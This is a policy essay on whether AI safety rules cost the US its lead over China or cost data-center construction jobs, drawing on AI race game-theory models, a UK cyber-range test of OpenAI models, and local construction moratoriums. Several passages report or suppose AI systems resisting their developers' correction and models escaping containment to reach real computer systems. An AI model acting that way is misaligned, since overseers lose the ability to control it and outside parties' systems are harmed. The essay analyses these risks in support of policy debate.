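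Testing and approval rules threaten the lead mainly if officials are slow. If *f* were 0.5, ten days of outside testing that delayed only the release would shorten the lead once, by five days. A nine-month review, about as long as the FDA now takes for a new drug, would shorten it by 4.5 months, or more if it also delayed internal use.

The argument that a delay would shrink the American lead is weakest against a disclosure requirement. Suppose that publishing a safety plan and a report on each model somehow delayed every model by a full day, that each delay also held up work on the next model, and that Chinese developers copied nothing. After ten models, a seven-month lead would have shrunk by ten days. A single decision about chip exports could change the lead by more than that.

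## Whether a faster race makes the country safer

A rule can shorten the American lead over China and still leave the United States safer, if the danger it removes is worse than the lost time. The last premise of the China argument contradicts this. Opponents of safety rules rarely defend the premise at length, perhaps because being ahead seems obviously safer than being behind. Being ahead often is safer, but how much safer depends on what a country does with its lead and where the danger comes from.

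### What a lead is worth

The most obvious reason to want a lead in AI is military. Abiri traces the idea to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who thought a much stronger country could keep the peace because weaker rivals would be foolish to attack it. The American military already uses AI to identify targets through Project Maven. Governments also want AI to break into computer networks, fly drones and analyze intelligence. If American agencies could find software flaws six months before Chinese agencies could, they would have time to exploit some and fix the rest.

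A country can lead in models and still trail in military power. If the American military takes two years to put a new model to use and the Chinese military takes one, a seven-month American lead in models would still leave China using a comparable model five months earlier. Hackers can use a new model the day they get it, so a lead of a few months probably matters most in cyber operations.

A lead may also give the United States influence over technical standards if it helps American products spread abroad before Chinese ones. Smith described this contest to the Senate. But few foreign customers would switch to a Chinese model because an American one arrived ten days late.

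One defense of a lead is that it gives the leader time for safety. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can spend three months checking a new model, while a developer whose rival is two weeks behind may feel that it can't. On this view, a rule that shortens the lead uses up time the leader could have spent on safety. But the leader could just as easily use that time to build the next model.

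### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

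A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

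*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/*e*, or to complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the chance of a disaster is 40 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of a disaster rises to 80 percent. In this model, a larger lead makes the world safer.

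More rivals can make it more dangerous. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of

*s* = μ/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and μ is the range of possible capabilities. A team that cuts its precautions improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But it suffers from its own lower safety only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely in a crowded race. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of a disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

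Armstrong and colleagues didn't include a regulator, but their first version of the race can be extended to show what one might do. In this example, an American leader is 0.1 ahead of another American developer and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one. Every enmity is 0.5, and ties go to the more capable team.

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | American leader | 0.2 | 80% |
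| Minimum safety of 0.5 for American developers | American leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| Minimum safety of 0.7 for American developers | Chinese developer | Just under 0.4 | Just over 60% |
| Minimum safety of 0.7 for all three | American leader | 0.8 | 20% |

Without a rule, the leader takes few precautions because the other American company is close behind. A minimum safety level of 0.5 prevents that company from going lower, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.6, the highest it can go before the Chinese developer would risk trying to overtake it. A minimum of 0.7 is above that limit. The Chinese developer can then win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.35 it would expect if it let the American leader win.

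The numbers are invented, but the example contains a good argument for each side. Opponents are right that a strict enough rule on American companies alone can let China win. They tend to overlook that a leading American developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer, since no Chinese model was among the top ten in early December. A domestic rule applies to both, so it can make the race between them safer without changing who leads.

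These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race has one finish line, the highest score always wins, and nobody copies anyone else. Real developers release a series of models, and a company that falls behind on one can catch up on the next. American companies may also mind losing to each other less than losing to China. If the enmity between the two American companies were only 0.2, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 without any rule, and a minimum of 0.5 would help much less.

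### When safety improvements backfire

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two governments that learn about a dangerous technology over time. At any point, each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 after a disaster. The enmity between them, *e*, is always below 1, so both governments would rather lose than have a disaster.

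Making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, where enmity is 0.3, both governments always deploy their most powerful version if each use carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is a little higher, a safer outcome is possible, in which the government that is behind waits. Above about 20 percent, the leader can hold back too. Engineers who reduced the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it would make each use safer, but they would also tempt the government that is behind to deploy, and the overall chance of a disaster would rise. Economists call this risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough, however, any further improvement lowers the overall risk.

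This finding counts more against some safety rules than others. Outside testing might do some harm as well as good if it persuaded generals to let a model make decisions they had previously kept for people. A rule against using untested models would be harder to offset, because it would limit deployment itself.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a larger lead isn't always safer. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology, and the danger grows if it catches up. But a fairly capable laggard uses the technology to avoid losing when enmity is high, and the danger then falls if it catches up. A lead can also provoke an attack, because a country that thinks its rival's AI will soon be able to find all its nuclear weapons might use them while it still can.

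Greater enmity never makes the race safer in either model. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away comes close to describing maximum enmity. If Chinese leaders feel the same about the United States, an American lead of several months may provoke them to take risks rather than discourage them.

A more recent model drops the assumption that the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) let a small advantage in performance raise the chance of victory by a little or a lot. They call a race more decisive when small advantages matter more, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. This complicates the China argument, because if a lead of a few weeks could decide the race, it would be very valuable, but both sides would also give up a lot of safety to get it.

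The models differ on whether it is safer for countries to know how far ahead they are. Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when nobody knows anyone's capability. In the model from Emery-Xu and colleagues, governments compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. Public information about both sides is less risky in that model than private information, except in highly decisive races. A CAISI estimate that Chinese models are eight months behind might therefore reduce competition, but an estimate of three weeks could increase it.

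Nobody has fitted any of these models to data on real AI developers, so we can't use them to estimate how large the effects are. They are most useful for identifying what an argument assumes. For example, to conclude that a shorter lead is more dangerous, an opponent of safety rules has to assume that the rules themselves don't raise the leader's safety.

### Abiri's three time horizons

Abiri argues that deregulation would make the country less secure even if it sped up American developers. He considers three periods from Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony: roughly the next year, one to three years ahead, and anything later. The first two periods, counted from the date of that testimony, are already over.

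For the near term, Abiri concentrates on disinformation and says that much of the reasoning also applies to cyberattacks. AI has made convincing fake images, voices and news stories very cheap to make. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down stock prices. Abiri proposes labels that record where a file came from, disclosure of how social media platforms choose what to show people, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm, all of which deregulation would give up.

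As an argument for AI safety rules, this is the weakest part of the case. The remedies apply mostly to platforms and media files, while SB 53 and the December bills apply to developers of frontier models. The evidence for labels is also narrow. OpenAI reported that its detector was more than 95 percent accurate on images from its own DALL·E system, even after common edits. A Russian intelligence unit could avoid that detector by using a different image generator.

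In the medium term, AI could help many more people make biological weapons. Abiri quotes a RAND report which found that language models make this easier for non-experts by supplying protocols and helping them solve problems at each step. Proposed defenses include testing models before release, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and more closely scrutinizing models trained with a lot of computing power. Companies in a hurry have little reason to do any of this voluntarily, and if one country drops its requirements, others may drop theirs to keep up.

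This argument applies much better to frontier safety rules, because a tester can check whether a model gives dangerous help before the public can use it. Screening DNA orders could be even more useful, since it works whichever model the customer used, including a Chinese one. It also wouldn't slow American AI developers down.

Abiri's long-term worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines roughly as AI that matches or exceeds people at strategically important kinds of thinking. A system that capable might pursue goals its developers didn't intend and resist their attempts to correct it. If it did, the country that deployed it first would gain nothing from winning the race. Abiri illustrates the danger with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which China steals the weights of an American model and both countries put speed ahead of safety.

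The scenario shows how a disaster could happen but not how likely one is. There is better evidence that developers have trouble containing the models they already have. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

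Abiri says the strongest case for deregulation includes what he calls the race-to-safe-first thesis, which holds that democracies must build AGI first so that authoritarian governments can't use it to entrench surveillance and repression. Someone who accepts this view can still want safety rules, because an American system that its developers can't control wouldn't protect democratic values. The thesis supports skipping precautions only if building a careful system late would be more dangerous than building a hasty one sooner.

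### The problem of fast diffusion

Abiri doubts that an American lead would last because AI spreads quickly. Researchers change jobs, developers publish their methods, and costs fall. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model fell from $20 to seven cents per million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes).

But dangerous abilities spread in the same way. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and publish the weights, an American rule that keeps a dangerous ability from the public will work only for those months. Abiri recognizes that nobody can recall or update weights that people have already downloaded, and concludes that countries must cooperate. That supports an international agreement but leaves open how much one country's rules can achieve without one.

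The value of a seven-month lead, or of a seven-month delay to a dangerous ability, depends on what people do with the time, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the lead as too short to matter while treating the delay as a great success. Seven months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but probably not long enough to redesign a country's defenses against biological attack.

The more Chinese developers rely on copying American models, the longer a rule that holds back an American model will keep the same dangerous ability out of Chinese ones. Copying therefore affects how much danger a rule removes, as well as how much it reduces the American lead.

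### National security as a reason for rules

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute on December 1, is the strongest recent evidence that frontier models are themselves a security problem. The institute, part of the British government, let OpenAI's models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. The network's designers had spent five months on it.

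GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier networks. As recently as April, it was news that any model could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

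The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping hackers, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave the model a head start. Someone using the public version couldn't simply tell it to break into a real company. But safeguards can fail, and a thief who stole the model's weights could try to remove them.

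The result supports testing before release. It gave officials specific information about a danger that they would otherwise have had to take OpenAI's word for, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by urging organizations to reassess their defenses. The institute also worked quickly, testing a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model within days. A rule requiring a similar test might delay releases very little, although somebody has to keep building harder tests in advance.

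OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. The AI Security Institute says it expects to test other companies' frontier models, but outsiders don't yet know how those models would perform on the same network. A legal duty to cooperate would give them that information about every American developer's models, including those of developers that wouldn't volunteer.

Supporters of the China argument can cite the same result. If Chinese models trail by four to nine months, they might reach this level between March and August 2027. That would give American and British defenders time to find weaknesses with the models before Chinese hackers have an equally good tool. The lag could be longer, as the AI Security Institute cautions that open models' recent gains don't predict whether they will match the latest jumps in cyber ability.

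Defenders may not make good use of that time. In September, an NCSC official warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Software makers had been issuing fixes at a record rate, but attacks hadn't risen to match. By late November, the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency blamed the falling cost of attacks largely on freely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

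An American rule could make developers check their customers more carefully, which would hurt the resellers, but it could not affect open models that hackers have already downloaded. The best defense against those models is to fix the weaknesses that hackers would exploit, and a lead in AI helps only if people use it to fix them.

### Whether restraint has to be mutual

Some critics think the race itself is the main danger. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, calls the warnings about China a "self-serving con" by people with money in AI. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, is not neutral either, since he is on the board of a super PAC that supports AI guardrails. He points out that the same administration that warns about China reopened sales of advanced chips to it. He also thinks China would probably slow down if the United States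 did, because Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and learn much from American models.

The point about chips is fair. His prediction about a Chinese slowdown is less certain, because it relies on copying that American companies are trying hard to stop.

Hyams offers the nuclear age as a model because the United States responded to the atomic bomb with international cooperation instead of a commercial free-for-all. The history is less encouraging than he suggests, since cooperation can exist alongside dangerous competition. Abiri quotes a study from Harvard's Belfer Center that found the nuclear program's leaders went ahead with tests before they understood the effects of fallout, because they were more afraid that deterrence would fail.

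The usual reply is that American restraint doesn't bind China. When Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, Sacks said the order had hobbled American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would only give power to "adversaries who do not share our values". American officials have also rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian governments would ignore it.

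An American rule can reduce accidents at American labs and misuse of American products whatever China does. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, better containment at OpenAI might have stopped them, while Chinese restraint would have made no difference. But an American rule can't make a Chinese company test its models, so it can't do much about a dangerous Chinese model. And if the main worry is that somebody will build an AI that nobody can control, one country's restraint may only change who builds it.

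The unilateral restraint objection is therefore weak against a rule on testing or security, but strong against a long pause. Even in the case of a pause, the United States could seek an agreement instead of racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side has to trust the other, because whichever broke the pact would be worse off. The United States is now doing roughly the opposite by trying to stop Chinese companies from learning from its models. That may be sensible, but it leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

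### How much danger a rule has to remove

To illustrate the comparison in the third premise, suppose every month of the American lead is equally valuable and losing all of it would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. A rule that used up a tenth of the lead would then have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points to break even. If losing the lead were only a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, one percentage point would be enough.

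The table does this for several rules, using the losses calculated earlier. Those calculations, except the one for the pause, are based on the assumption that half of any American delay passes on to Chinese developers through copying.

| Rule | Lead lost | Reduction needed if losing the lead is as bad as a catastrophe | Reduction needed if it is a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days of testing before release | 5 days | 2 points | 0.2 points |
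| A 2.5-month wait before a new model helps build the next | 0.4 months per model | 6 points per model | 0.6 points per model |
| A nine-month review before release | 4.5 months | 64 points | 6 points |
| A six-month pause, with a fifth of the delay passing to China | 4.8 months | 69 points | 7 points |

The reduction of two percentage points can build up over years rather than come from a single safety test, because every later model is tested too. The delay to releases shortens the lead only once.

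Assuming that every month of lead is equally valuable probably makes the strict rules look better than they should. Losing a month could matter far more when the lead is one month than when it is seven. But some catastrophes, such as the theft of a model's weights, would also destroy the lead, so a rule that prevented one would protect the lead as well as safety.

Two people may therefore disagree about the nine-month review even if they agree about how long it would take. One might think losing the lead would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, and the other that it would be an expensive setback. Measuring Chinese models can't settle that disagreement, but the disagreement hardly matters for a published safety plan, which shortens the lead so little that even a tiny reduction in risk would justify it.

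## Whether AI safety rules affect data center construction

The jobs argument assumes that safety rules reduce AI investment, much of which goes into data centers. A law can reduce construction directly by limiting it, or indirectly by making the models that run in data centers less profitable. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits construction, so they could only reduce it indirectly.

### Rules that follow the developer

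SB 53 applies to a company because of the models it trains and the business it does in California, wherever its computers are. A developer covered by the law has to publish the same safety plan whether it trains a model in Texas or in Fresno. If a data center would cost $10 billion to build in California and $9.5 billion in Texas, and complying with SB 53 costs $1 million, the company pays that $1 million in either state. California may well lose the project because Texas is $500 million cheaper, but SB 53 doesn't affect that difference.

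A state could drive data centers away if its AI law covered only models trained or run on computers inside its borders. It could also lose one if a developer stopped doing business there altogether, as Lofgren feared, but few developers would leave over a duty that costs so little to meet.

A state can lose offices and research staff more easily than data centers, because some parts of a state law depend on where people work. For example, SB 53's protection for employees who report safety risks probably matters most for staff in California. A company that disliked this protection could hire its next research team in Seattle. OpenAI warned of this kind of loss in its letter against SB 1047, though the jobs would stay in the country.

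A company can't avoid a federal rule by moving to another state, or by building abroad if the rule covers every model sold in the United States.

### How a safety rule could reduce building

Companies build data centers because they expect to earn money from the models that run there. Let *V* be the value today of everything a data center would earn without the rule, after running costs, and *C* the cost of building it. Let *p* be the chance that regulators block the models the company planned to run there, and *h* the share of earnings it would lose if they did. The project is still worth building if

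*V* × (1 − *p* × *h*) > *C*

The company could run older models in the building or rent it to someone else, so *h* is usually below one. For example, suppose a $10 billion data center would earn $11 billion, or half that after a block. The company should cancel the project if it thinks the chance of a block is above about 18 percent. The table shows the threshold for other invented projects.

| Earnings without the rule, per dollar of building cost | Threshold if a block halves earnings | Threshold if a block cuts earnings by a fifth |
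|---|---|---|
| $1.02 | 4% | 10% |
| $1.10 | 18% | 45% |
| $1.30 | 46% | Worth building even if a block is certain |

The indirect route is therefore believable when a project is barely profitable and a rule lets officials refuse approval. It is much less believable for a disclosure law, under which *p* is zero and the $1 million compliance cost is 0.01 percent of a $10 billion project. Under a limit on capability growth, developers would still need data centers to serve their users.

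Even if a safety rule reduced demand for data centers, construction might not fall for a while. Suppose companies want to build 50 gigawatts of data centers in a year, but there is only enough grid equipment and skilled labor for 40. If a rule cut demand to 45 gigawatts, companies would still build 40. This may be close to the actual situation, since Smith told the Senate that electricians were scarce and OpenAI complained of two-year waits for equipment.

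### Location and investment since the state laws

Developers choose sites mainly for electricity, land and fiber-optic connections. Google and OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that power was a main obstacle to building. Amazon's new AI campus in Texas will have its own gas plant and won't initially connect to the wider grid, according to Tech Brew. Taxes also matter. Virginia's sales tax exemption helped make the state the world's biggest data center destination, according to the Associated Press' *Data center demand is making bedfellows of construction unions, tech industry* (2026). A state that wanted more data centers could probably attract more by cutting that kind of tax than by repealing a safety plan requirement.

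Companies have kept building data centers since Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, October 2026) found that the largest technology companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects despite state restrictions. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts of data centers to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. No company appears to have publicly blamed either law for a canceled data center.

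This is reasonable evidence against a large effect but little evidence against a small one. If the two laws had reduced construction from 39 gigawatts to 38, nobody could detect the difference in the middle of a boom. Companies also planned many of the buildings due to open in 2027 before either law existed. Neither state requires approval before release, so evidence about the effect of a licensing law would have to come from elsewhere.

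OpenAI's lobbying suggests that it doesn't think safety rules threaten its data center plans. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected the law to delay construction. In September, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also backing a new coalition that hoped to prevent moratoriums on construction.

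### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

One federal bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, links safety rules to construction. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it on March 25, 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate version that day, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

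The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers facilities that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power per server rack. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so crews would have to stop work on unfinished buildings. The ban would also apply to upgrades of existing data centers.

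The pause would last until Congress passed laws that met three sets of conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release.
- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and there would have to be policies "to prevent job displacement".
- New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Nearby communities could reject them, and the projects would have to create union jobs.

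The bill's construction ban would cost construction workers their jobs within days, so the first premise of the jobs argument is clearly true of this bill. But approval before release is one of the conditions for ending the ban, so once the ban was in force, a safety law requiring that approval would help bring the jobs back.

Opponents can fairly reply that the other conditions are so broad that the pause might last for years. A law like the MONITOR Act would meet only the first condition, and it is hard to see what law could prevent AI from displacing workers.

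The bill would also ban exports of chips and other AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Sanders intends the ban to stop a global race to automate jobs. The ban would make it harder for American companies to move their data centers overseas during the pause, though foreign companies could still build with hardware from other countries.

Supporters want the pause for different reasons. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the bill would slow AI development to give democracy "a chance to catch up". Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a national moratorium until data centers no longer harm "air, water, and power bills", according to his office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Someone with Pallone's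 concerns might accept strong rules on electricity without asking for a safety law.

On November 17, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, a group of House members and members-elect called for the bill to be passed. They included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine, who complained about energy prices and pollution, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The House version was still in committee, and the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce both versions in January. If the bill passed, President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could still veto it.

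### Local construction pauses

States and towns have already paused data center construction. Local leaders worry mainly about electricity and water bills, neighborhoods and the environment, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The reasons for the pauses mostly have little to do with what AI models can do. The four cities in the table come from Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). MeriTalk SLG describes the New York order, and the Texas entry comes from the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

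| Place | Pause | Stated concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Edmond, Oklahoma | No rezoning or building permits until June 30, 2027 | Land use, and time to consider rules |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135 days | Power, water, noise, air quality, traffic |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | No applications for four months from August 2026 | Power, water, noise, emergency response |
| Boise, Idaho | No "mega data centers" | Power, water, land, noise |
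| New York State | No new state environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year | Environment, electricity bills, benefits to communities |
| Texas | No new grid connections until an audit finishes | The electric grid |

Estimates of the number of such measures vary widely. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local laws by August 2026, including laws that restrict data centers without banning them. Tom's Hardware mentions more than 300 moratoriums in October.

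The pauses have delayed less construction than these totals suggest. SemiAnalysis checked each planned project and found about 21 gigawatts in areas with moratoriums. It expected only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, to be delayed, because most moratoriums didn't cover the project's site, didn't affect the permits it needed or didn't overlap with its schedule. Boise, for example, had received no applications for the kind of data center it banned. The estimate excludes the pause in Texas and any projects that developers didn't propose because they felt unwelcome. But if bans delay only about a ninth of the planned capacity in the areas they cover, a law that just requires a published safety plan is unlikely to delay more.

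Developers can also move their projects. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for a national pause, reports in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that one project moved across the state line after opposition in Memphis. The construction jobs moved with it, though perhaps not too far for the same workers to commute.

These pauses will make it harder to measure any effect of the state safety laws. New York has both the RAISE Act and a one-year pause on very large data centers. In California, local governments have passed or proposed at least 26 bans, pauses or resolutions since June, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026). If construction in either state falls in 2027, the limits on construction would be a much more likely cause than the safety law, though opponents of safety rules may blame the law.

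### Who makes the jobs argument locally

Building trades unions make the jobs argument most visibly at local meetings, where their members are sometimes the only people speaking in favor of a project. Rob Bair, head of Pennsylvania's building trades council, told the Associated Press that data centers "create a hell of a lot of construction jobs". In Joliet, Illinois, union members sat in the front row of a council meeting with "vote yes for union jobs" signs. One resident complained that the members had bullied people on the way in.

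The unions have a lot of work at stake. Data centers account for at least 40 percent of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in the Columbus area, by one official's estimate, and at least half for an electricians' local in the Washington area. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years and is now assembling a class of more than 200. These are the unions' own figures, but they help explain why members attend hearings.

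Matthew Aracich, who leads a building trades council on Long Island, wrote one of the fuller versions of the argument two days after Hochul announced New York's pause. *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* (Aracich, 2026) argues that the pause "halts investment and eliminates jobs" while neighboring states draw the projects away. He says a proposed data center in Brookhaven would support thousands of union jobs and bring tens of millions of dollars in local tax revenue over its lifetime.

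Aracich is probably right that Long Island could lose work, though workers in another state would gain it. He named Virginia, Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania as rivals, but by the end of August Texas had halted approvals and Pennsylvania had tightened its rules.

The American Infrastructure Alliance, which OpenAI joined in September, also includes Blackstone, SoftBank and several unions. It plans campaigns in seven states and offers to help officials write standards for data centers. Kenneth Cooper, president of the electricians' union, said blanket bans would "threaten good middle-class jobs". In the alliance's own Ohio poll, 67 percent of people had an unfavorable view of data centers and 18 percent a favorable one. Opinion reversed when the poll included pledges of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The poll combined all three pledges, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the jobs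 pledge.

These union leaders oppose bans on construction, and Aracich invites "vigorous review" of individual projects. The building trades have also fought milder construction rules, such as an Illinois proposal to make data centers supply their own energy. But none of these leaders was arguing against a duty to test AI models, so their support for data centers is weak evidence of opposition to a law like SB 53. The building trades do sometimes repeat the industry's claim that the country is in a race with China, so they could become the industry's allies against safety rules as well.

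### Jobs as a reason for AI rules

Many people want AI rules because they expect AI to take jobs. The Sanders bill quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The environmental group Food & Water Watch cites a similar forecast in its letter calling for a national construction pause, and adds that overall unemployment could rise by up to 20 percent.

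These are predictions by executives who sell the technology, not counts of jobs already lost. If they are even partly right, the losses could far outnumber the jobs in data center construction. But the predictions do little to support the safety rules now in force, because a company can publish a safety plan, report every incident and still sell a model that replaces accountants. A long development pause would delay such losses, and an approval rule might prevent some if officials considered employment as well as safety.

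Unions are split over AI. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wants states to stop AI from surveilling workers or making health care decisions without human oversight. The Teamsters want to require a person on board driverless trucks and taxis. In *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (Portside, 2026), the labor organizer Stephen Lerner calls on unions to oppose the data centers themselves.

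Electricians and truck drivers can both be right about their own jobs. Arthur Wheaton, who studies labor at Cornell, told Bomey, "One loses, the other might gain."

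## How data center job figures are produced

Job figures for data centers range from a few dozen at one site to several million across the country. They differ partly because people count different kinds of work. Most of the largest figures come from economic models rather than payrolls.

### Four kinds of job

Construction jobs last while crews clear the land, put up the building and install its wiring and cooling. Operations jobs last as long as the data center runs, and include technicians, engineers, mechanics and guards. Supplier jobs, which economists call indirect, are at companies that sell things like concrete and electricity to the builder or operator. Jobs from workers' spending, which economists call induced, are at the restaurants and shops where all these workers spend their pay.

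Some of the best figures come from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by JLARC, the state's legislative audit commission. According to the report, a typical 250,000-square-foot building takes 12 to 18 months to build. About 1,500 people work on the site at the peak of construction, and about 50 work there full time once the building opens. That is one worker for every 5,000 square feet, compared with one for every 650 in some distribution centers. The jobs pay well, at about $100,000 a year on average.

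About half of those 50 people work for contractors, so a company could honestly report either about 25 jobs or 50 for the same building. Some operations jobs may also be outside the area. The labor data company Lightcast found in *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* that 10.2 percent of job postings for data center technicians and engineers in 2025 were for remote work, up from 6.7 percent in 2022.

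### From an announcement to lasting jobs

Suppose a company announces a data center that will "create 1,600 jobs". It plans to employ 1,500 builders for two years and then 100 operators. Construction provides 1,500 × 2 = 3,000 job-years of work, and 100 jobs continue after the builders leave. The operators would need 30 years to match that amount of work, so the construction jobs are not trivial.

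Even 3,000 job-years may be too high. If 1,500 is the crew's peak size and 900 is its average over the two years, construction provides 1,800 job-years.

Many of the builders may also come from elsewhere. Quartz (2026) cites research on boomtowns in the American West where 60 percent of the workers came from outside the area. At that rate, local people would get 1,200 of the original 3,000 job-years. The outside workers' jobs still count in a national total, but they do much less for employment among existing county residents.

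Temporary construction jobs can add up to a career in places where companies keep building data centers. JLARC heard that many Virginia workers move from one data center project to the next without leaving the state. One electrical union's apprenticeship program grew from 300 people per course to 500 in a few years.

### How an input-output estimate works

Supplier jobs and jobs from workers' spending are hard to count directly, because a restaurant doesn't record which of its waiters owes a job to a data center. Analysts usually calculate these jobs with an input-output model, which is built around a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. The calculation has five steps:

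1. The analyst enters the project's spending or number of workers.
2. The model removes spending that leaves the area, such as the price of servers made abroad.
3. It divides the rest among local suppliers, then among those suppliers' own suppliers, and so on.
4. It adds the local spending of everyone who earns wages along the way.
5. It converts the dollars into jobs, using the average number of workers per dollar of sales in each industry.

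The repeated rounds of spending add up to a simple formula. If each dollar spent locally leads to another *r* dollars of local spending, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.3, each dollar produces about $1.43 of local spending. A full model makes this calculation for many industries at once. If *f* is the list of initial spending by industry and *A* is the table of purchases per dollar of sales, total sales are (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

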